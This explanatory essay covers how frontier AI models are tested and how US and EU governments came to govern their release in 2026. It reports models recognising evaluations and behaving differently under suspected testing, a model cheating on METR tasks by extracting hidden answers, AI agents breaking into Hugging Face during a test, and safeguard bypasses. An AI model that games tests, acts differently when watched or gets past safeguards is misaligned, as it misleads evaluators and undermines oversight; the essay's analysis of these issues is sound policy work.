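Safety is hard to test partly because models can often tell when someone is testing them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were tests. The models ranked a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. Because the researchers prompted the models to look for tests, the result does not show how often models think about being tested without a prompt, or whether they act on it. On how often, *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites research that found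 internal signs of recognition in about 26 per cent of the problems in one coding benchmark and in fewer than 1 per cent of real conversations.

It is less clear whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that controlled simulated robots. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of hazardous tasks when it appeared to suspect a test, and in 39 per cent otherwise. Suspicion may not have caused this difference, because an obviously artificial task may be both easier to recognise as a test and easier to refuse. *SayDo* found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. Experiments that change a model's awareness are better evidence of cause. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites one in which Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less inclined to mention that it was in a test, and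 the model then misbehaved more in some cases. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that other researchers found effects that differed in size and direction from model to model.

An authority therefore can't add a fixed correction to every score. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give any verdict on a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test. Whether such a refusal would keep a model off the market depends on who has the burden of proof.

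Evaluators can also get very different results from the same data. METR usually estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Of the public models METR had tested this way, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated the most, for example by extracting hidden answers. Its estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. A rule against releasing models with time horizons above 40 hours would have cleared or blocked the model depending on how METR scored the cheating. METR considered none of the figures robust. It still judged that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, relying partly on test scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put the model below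 even the lower, High threshold.

Better access does not always produce a clear answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. METR had much more internal information for this assessment than when it tested Claude Mythos 5.2. Much of the confidential evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain about it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that models' abilities in AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

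Some problems appear only in use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. They also describe researchers who got past models' safety training by rewording harmful requests. These examples concern reliability and safeguards more than unexpected new abilities. OpenAI's agents carried out the break-in at Hugging Face during a test, so the problem was discovered before release but too late to prevent harm.

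### How long testing takes

Fortune (2026) reported that a framework under discussion in Washington included a 30-day review, during which the government would keep models in high-security environments. Some testing fits easily within 30 days. For example, METR had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days. METR took much longer to produce its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. It began the assessment on 16 February and published the report on 19 May. The table compares these examples, and the two months that the GPT-4 tester said it took to find some capabilities, with reviews of 30, 45 and 90 days.

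| Work | Time taken | 30 days | 45 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tests of Opus 5.5 | 10 business days | Enough | Enough | Enough |
| Finding some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities | About 2 months | Too short | Too short | Enough |
| METR's assessment of four companies, including publication | 92 days | Too short | Too short | Just too short |

A 90-day review would also be slow compared with the rate of new releases. METR published summaries of its tests of four Anthropic models between June and November 2026, at intervals of 84, 21 and 48 days. If Anthropic had submitted the models at those intervals, each model after the first would have arrived before the review of the previous one ended.

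More days do not help much if testers lack other resources. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that several evaluators often have to share one connection to a model, with a cap on its use. One company planned a harder cybersecurity test based on unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. It would have had to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments for them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, thinks outsiders should test models during training, because a badly behaved model can already do harm then. Earlier testing would also leave less to do in the final weeks, but the finished model would still need checking.

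### Who does the testing

Outside testers usually depend on the model's developer for what they see. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said the staff checked only for confidential information and changed none of its conclusions, but it warned readers not to regard the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

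METR obtained more freedom for its assessment of the four companies. None of them could veto the public report, though each could withdraw without anyone announcing it. METR admitted that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on the companies' "good side" because the companies grant access voluntarily.

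Government testers have the same problem if they rely on agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes agreements that let the US government's testing centre, CAISI, examine models before and after release. Tech Policy Press objects that CAISI depends on voluntary cooperation, concentrates on national security and calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

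Better technical arrangements can solve part of the problem. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a "double-blind" audit of Google's Gemini by the research institute AVERI. The test ran in a sealed computing environment that hid the questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI, so Google could not have trained the model on the questions. But AVERI gave its findings to Google in confidence, and nobody published a safety score.

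Embedded evaluators see far more, and Amodei promised in September to admit them to Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive findings. For METR's November assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the removal and publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to trust METR's judgement.

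Amodei compared these evaluators to bank supervisors. In the United States, government examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. They have a legal right to see a bank's records, and their agencies can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence and staff for such a role, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. The argument seems right about authority, which only a government could provide. But authority does little good if supervisors hesitate to use it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from the Federal Reserve's supervisors.

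The way evaluators are funded raises further doubts. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out that Anthropic also says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it free use of their models.

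*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes less direct ties, in which billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and staff move among all three. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises an independence standard that a group of evaluators has adopted, because its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR replied that he had joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say the field is small and former employees are well suited to the work.

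None of these ties proves that a finding was wrong, and METR has published criticism of the companies it depends on. The more serious weakness is that a company can choose its evaluator and decide whether to invite it back. Drug companies pay fees to the FDA, but they cannot take their applications to a more lenient agency. An authority could charge developers a levy, assign the evaluators, and guarantee those evaluators access and the right to publish. Evaluators would then have much less reason to please the company, even if they had once worked there.

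### Opposite conclusions from weak tests

Some people conclude from this that a safety condition is premature, because an authority would block harmless models on poor evidence. Others think the models should not be released yet, because nobody can show that they are safe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Mills that he did not believe AI could be safely scaled at all.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 70 per cent of the dangerous ones but also fails 20 per cent of the safe ones. It will fail 35 dangerous models and 190 safe ones, and pass 15 dangerous models and 760 safe ones. An opponent of the condition can point out that more than four-fifths of the models it blocks are harmless. A supporter can answer that the share of dangerous models among those released falls from 5 per cent to about 2 per cent. Someone who wants to stop releases altogether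 will object that 15 dangerous models still pass.

They can all accept these figures and still disagree, because they make different assumptions about the burden of proof. Those who call a condition premature assume a model may go on sale unless the authority has good evidence against it, so they treat uncertainty as a reason to allow release. Those who call release premature assume the developer must provide good evidence of safety, so for them uncertainty is a reason to wait. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers that closely resembles Collingridge's. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, recommends improving the evidence in the meantime by having companies design their own safety practices and disclose the results, with government bodies checking their claims.

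The calculation overstates the value of testing if the most dangerous models are also the best at recognising a test. A test that catches 70 per cent of dangerous models might then miss the worst of them. This matters most for tests of a model's tendencies. Capability tests are less affected, because a high score is much stronger evidence that a model has a capability than a low score is that it lacks one. A model that has completed an attack on a practice network without cheating can clearly do it, whether or not it recognised the test. An authority could therefore reasonably require a safety case from any developer whose model had shown a dangerous capability, even while tests of tendencies remained weak. People would still dispute who should bear the burden of proof for a model that had shown nothing alarming.

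## How the US government came to control releases in 2026

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Donald Trump repealed his predecessor's executive order on AI, as he had promised during his campaign. Seventeen months later, his officials were approving the individual companies that could use OpenAI's newest model. Trump's administration disliked regulation and was anxious to stay ahead of China, so few governments seemed less likely to delay American models on safety grounds. The fact that it still delayed them is evidence that rivalry does not rule out restraint, although the delays lasted only weeks and no law required companies to get approval before release.

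### The alarm over Mythos

The alarm began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and described its skill at hacking. That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street banks about the model (Fortune, 2026).

The White House then began to control who could use Mythos. According to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos in tests by OpenAI and the British government, but US officials looked less closely at OpenAI's plans to expand access.

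In May, officials disagreed about what to do next. The Commerce Department, which runs CAISI, wanted to stay in charge of testing, and the intelligence agencies wanted to take over. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested a system like the FDA's drug approval process. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

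Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and more than 60 other supporters urged him to go further by testing and approving powerful models before their release. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, 87 per cent of Republican voters said the government should be able to block models that threaten national security. The figure probably overstates support for any actual rule, because the institute campaigns for such a power and few people would tell a pollster that they oppose blocking a threat to national security.

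### The cancelled signing

Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May that would have let companies voluntarily give the government their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. The White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some of the invited executives were already on their way. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

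*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until March, had phoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could turn into de facto licensing, in which the government controls releases as if through licenses, although no law establishes them. Semafor reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies would have been among those asked to submit models, also lobbied against the order, while OpenAI supported it. Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) mentions a simpler explanation, that several chief executives could not attend. Trump's own explanation fits better with what followed, because his aides shortened the review rather than only finding a new date.

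WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits Wiles, Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, with reviving the plan. Executives at several large AI companies had told them that models would only get more powerful and that the White House could not put off an order forever. Trump signed the order on 2 June, after his aides cut the review period from 90 days to 30 and changed little else.

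Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying new models, according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). A review that never delays a release must fit into the time a company already planned between finishing a model and launching it. That time is too short for slower tests, like those that found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities.

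### Executive Order 14409

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the text of Executive Order 14409, deals mostly with the government's own defences against hackers. Section 3, which covers AI models, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

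Section 3 also told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could:

- ask the government whether a model they are developing is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who would use the model to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as banks and power grids.

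Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though news reports often described them as a review before public release. The order sets no separate review for public release and no pass mark, and it does not authorise officials to refuse a release. Of the forms a safety condition can take, this most resembles testing by an outsider, except that the developer can decline the test.

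Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. Opponents had feared such a requirement, but the disclaimer applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws. These included the Commerce Department's power over exports, which it used against Anthropic ten days later.

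The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that a developer may not know in advance whether its model meets a classified threshold, and that the public gets no chance to comment on the threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the order could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the dangers.

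The criteria are narrow by design. The benchmark measures only cyber capability, which is one of the four dangers Amodei wanted tests for. Alder's model, which gave novices too much help with a pathogen, would not be a covered frontier model unless it was also good at hacking. A model that deceived its users or resisted correction could escape review for the same reason.

### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

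When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, it also released Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected organisations that defend computer systems. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either version inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

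Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made it identify software flaws. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported officials' claims that the method gave access to the full hacking ability of the more advanced model, and that Anthropic had not taken their concerns seriously. A source close to the company replied that officials had at first given Anthropic no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes.

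Anthropic also disputed the danger. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could match the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. It also reported that researchers at CAISI considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. This account is more specific than the government's, but it comes from the company with the most to lose. Outsiders would need to see the evidence behind the directive to judge between the two accounts.

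Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would essentially stop all new releases if officials did this to every company, because nobody yet knows how to make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the legal basis for the controls was doubtful. The department relied on a power to control new technologies essential to national security and on a rule about goods that might reach foreign military intelligence services. It had apparently never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had held in published opinions since 2009 that using other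 online software was not one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, and the case was still pending when the controls ended.

The department eased the controls on 26 June by letting Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and it lifted them on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' method in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The company had also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and to assign staff to work with them. Fable returned on 1 July, after 19 days. If Anthropic is right about the bypass, the shutdown itself did little to make users safer, and the government mainly gained more cooperation from the company.

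### The staged release of GPT-5.6

While Fable was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave access to about 20 companies that the government had approved. OpenAI had expected that it might have to stage the release, but not that officials would vet each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

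OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". It had accepted the limits because it thought they were the best route to a wide release within weeks. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, and two days later OpenAI released the model to the public. In *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*, Smillie (2026) reported that Sam Altman did not say what the changes were. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the 13-day delay made GPT-5.6 safer.

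Hostility toward Anthropic cannot explain why the government restricted both companies. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The export controls could have been a continuation of that quarrel, but OpenAI also had to wait, even though it was on much better terms with the administration. Axios' source said officials had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. The quarrel may still explain why Anthropic received a legal order and OpenAI a request.

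Officials also kept some control over who could use the models. In July, Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) cited a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the partner lists of their cybersecurity programmes. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

### A secret framework and a public accord

The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. CBS News reported on 10 September that it was still secret. More than a month later, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the public still did not know which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

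The next agreement was public. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensures that they do not break into other systems.
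2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

The accord covers many more dangers than the June order and applies both before and after release. But it creates no legal duties and gives the auditors no veto. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. At the unveiling, the vice president also said the administration would rather work with the companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

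The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to several at a meeting with the White House's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and each company still chooses its own auditor.

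### Is it licensing?

The White House denies that it licenses models. When Axios reported the green light for GPT-5.6 in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), an official responded that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited section 3(c) and described all tests and meetings as voluntary. But a week earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said that the government worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, which makes the denial harder to believe.

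Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues the opposite in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step created a licensing system but believes the steps together did, because the government now decides what standard a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public may have it. In his view, the export controls on Anthropic serve as a threat to every other developer. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what had happened to Fable.

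The official was right that no statute or order required OpenAI to wait. The only evidence of what would have happened if it had refused comes from Anthropic. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and the government then used export controls. One case does not prove that officials would have done the same to OpenAI, but its managers could reasonably have feared it. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares, and investors would be wary of a company whose main product the government might switch off. For these two companies in June and July, Conner's description seems closer to the truth. Whether it fits later releases depends on a framework that outsiders have not seen.

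Others wanted the government to be able to hold models back but disliked how it did so. On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic repeated that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Altman told an interviewer that government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". Frazier and Rozenshtein thought even the original 90-day review was worth its drawbacks. Conner himself allows that acting on Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic and OpenAI both had reasons to sound cooperative while they negotiated, but Anthropic had called for the government to have a power to block releases before the government used one against it.

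### Coverage, enforcement and waivers

None of the government's three approaches passes all three tests for a binding condition:

| | Coverage | Outside enforcement | No waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Models above a secret cyber threshold, if the developer takes part | None | Officials can change or ignore the process |
| Restrictions in June and July | Anthropic and OpenAI | Commerce Department, on disputed legal authority | Officials could lift them for any reason |
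| September accord | Six companies | None | A company can abandon its promises |

The gaps in coverage matter because other developers are close behind. The six signatories do not include Microsoft, which also develops frontier models, or any Chinese company. Anthropic said that other models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could match the Fable demonstration, so taking Fable offline did not keep that ability from anyone.

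The government was most successful at enforcement. The Commerce Department used one letter to take a model away from hundreds of millions of people within hours, faster than the FDA recovered Elixir Sulfanilamide in 1937. But the letter worked because Anthropic hosts its own models and chose to comply. The department could not have recalled published weights, and a court might have overturned the letter.

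The evidence on waivers is mixed. Trump cancelled the May signing explicitly to protect the lead over China, and a condition that depends on his view of the race clearly fails the test. But the race was just as close in June, when his officials restricted two of the best American models. Rivalry was part of the reason in Anthropic's case, because the government wanted to keep hacking ability away from foreign intelligence services. Fear of a rival can therefore lead a government to hold back a model when the danger is that the rival will use it. It is much less likely to do so when the danger is an accident or a model that its developer cannot control.

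### Secrecy and discretion

Officials had some good reasons to act informally. They responded to a new danger within weeks, while Congress took years to regulate drugs, aircraft and steamboats. They also had reason to keep the cyber benchmark secret, because developers could train a model to do well or badly on questions they had seen, and attackers could learn which abilities to look for. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish who decides, on what grounds and by what date, and how a developer can appeal. In July Fortune quoted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, calling the policy "regulation without transparent or complete rules".

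When the rules are secret, a developer cannot design a model to meet them and has to concentrate on keeping officials happy. Secrecy also makes favouritism hard for anyone outside the government to detect. A trusted partner can use a powerful model weeks before its competitors, and Ropes & Gray expects the choice of partners to affect competition. Conner imagines the administration giving the Republican Party early access before an election and denying it to the Democrats, or blocking one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. He does not claim that either has happened.

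Retaliation is just as hard to rule out, because the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the supply-chain designation when it imposed the export controls. The controls may have been a sincere response to the Amazon researchers' findings, and the restrictions on OpenAI make that more plausible. But a developer that suspects political punishment has less reason to report its safety problems to officials who could use them against it, and a safety condition depends heavily on those reports.

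Informal control is also easy to reverse. The administration cancelled its order and signed a shorter version 12 days later, then banned a model and approved it within three weeks. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that, without an order, the government would make case-by-case deals, which the former White House adviser Dean Ball called "opaque and essentially lawless". The deals continued after Trump signed the order. A later president could revoke it as easily as Trump revoked his predecessor's, or remove section 3(c) and make the review compulsory. Sacks opposed the order partly because he feared the review would become compulsory.

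## Laws and bills that would make safety a condition

A statute is harder to undo than an executive order, so supporters of a safety condition and companies that dislike informal control both want lawmakers to settle the rules. By early December 2026, California and the European Union had laws in force for frontier models, and New York and Illinois had enacted laws like California's. Members of Congress had written several bills, some much stricter, but Congress had passed none.

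### The state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks and of how far it used outside evaluators. It must report any critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and regularly send the office a summary of the risks from its internal use of models. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

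SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a release. Alder could publish the result of its failed pathogen test, explain why its framework still allowed a launch, and launch the same day. If it broke its framework, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million per violation, far less than a three-week lead over Birch would be worth. Alder could also weaken the framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and it would then have to follow only the weaker version.

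New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's law closely. Developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and they have 72 hours to report an incident. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* describes the New York, California and Illinois laws as based on the same three duties: transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The institute, a free-market think tank, considers compulsory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

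Lawmakers in two of these states had tried to make safety a condition of release. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned the release of a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The New York legislature passed a similar ban in the original RAISE Act, but dropped it in amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul. Both states gave up the ban, the only clause that would have set this condition, but kept the duties to publish and report.

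### SB 53 in its first year

An early dispute over SB 53 depended on how a company had worded its own safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity. It replied that the framework required the extra safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous. OpenAI was therefore interpreting a rule it had written itself. Without SB 53, though, critics could have accused the company only of breaking a promise.

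*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, judges the law mainly as a way of gathering evidence for later policies. By that standard it has had some success, since New York and Illinois copied it. But several basic choices remain open a year after it passed, including which companies it should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports. The report recommends that California make sure it learns enough about serious incidents and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also notes that in the same year models found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. SB 53 could not have prevented this, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the developer.

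### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the EU threshold. It must also test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights and report serious incidents. These duties apply to anyone who puts such a model on the European market, wherever they are based and even if they publish the weights.

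A developer does not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, but the Commission can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall one. This power to block a model is stronger than anything in the American state laws. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

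Competition has weakened a different part of the Act. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as machinery, it moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission had proposed the delay as part of a package to make European companies more competitive, though it also argued that technical standards were late and companies could not comply without them. The duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, possibly because few European companies make such models. Those duties fall mostly on foreign firms, while thousands of European businesses would have had to pay to comply with the high-risk rules.

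### From private audits to licences

Federal proposals became much stricter in the second half of 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It was 269 pages long (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026) and also covered workforce training and AI literacy (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). For frontier models, it relied on private audits and did not let the federal government block a release (IAPP, *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*). In July, its sponsors introduced the frontier rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which added emergency powers. Trahan later revised it. Two more bills and a draft from an advocacy group followed in early December.

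| Proposal | Who tests | What can stop a model | Internal use | State laws | Status and timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed independent organisations | A temporary emergency order from the Commerce Secretary | Emergency orders cover it in the July version | July version overrides state laws on the same subjects; revised version leaves stronger ones in place | Introduced 23 July; frameworks due a year after enactment in the July version |
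| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Tests come before internal deployment too | Stronger state laws stand | Draft text 2 December; emergency powers start almost at once, most duties after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Lack of approval | Approval concerns release | Stronger state laws stand | Introduced 3 December |
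| AI Threat Prevention Act (Future of Life Institute) | Independent testers | A ban on the most dangerous systems | Tests come before use | Not stated in its summary | Published 4 December |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it | Orders can cover use as well as release | Overrides state frontier laws | Leaked 16 October; Anthropic has promised changes |

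The July version of FRONTIER sets out three tiers of developer, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on it at release. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI over three years must also have a framework and an annual audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending must hire a licensed organisation to assess them continuously. If that organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

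The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, so the government could hold a model back for 135 days before it needed a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The fine for breaking an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day. A developer that defied an order for 90 days could therefore be fined up to $900 million for a single violation, about 2 per cent of the $40 billion that shareholders in a $2 trillion company might lose from a three-month delay. The threat of criminal charges for wilful violations would probably deter managers more than the fine.

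The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a power to block releases, but its definitions leave gaps. Officials could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, so models would fall outside the law as training became cheaper. A start-up that spent $10 billion but earned little would avoid the continuous assessment, and so would an open-weight developer that gave its models away.

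Assessors would ask whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Alder could count staying ahead of Birch, or of a foreign state, as a benefit, which would in effect be a waiver. The bill treats marginal risk more carefully, but inconsistently. It counts help with a weapon only if the help is "not publicly available", so Alder might argue that Birch's launch had already made the help public. But another clause excludes already accessible information only if people can get it from "a source other than a foundation model", which suggests that Birch's launch should not excuse Alder's.

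### What the December bills add

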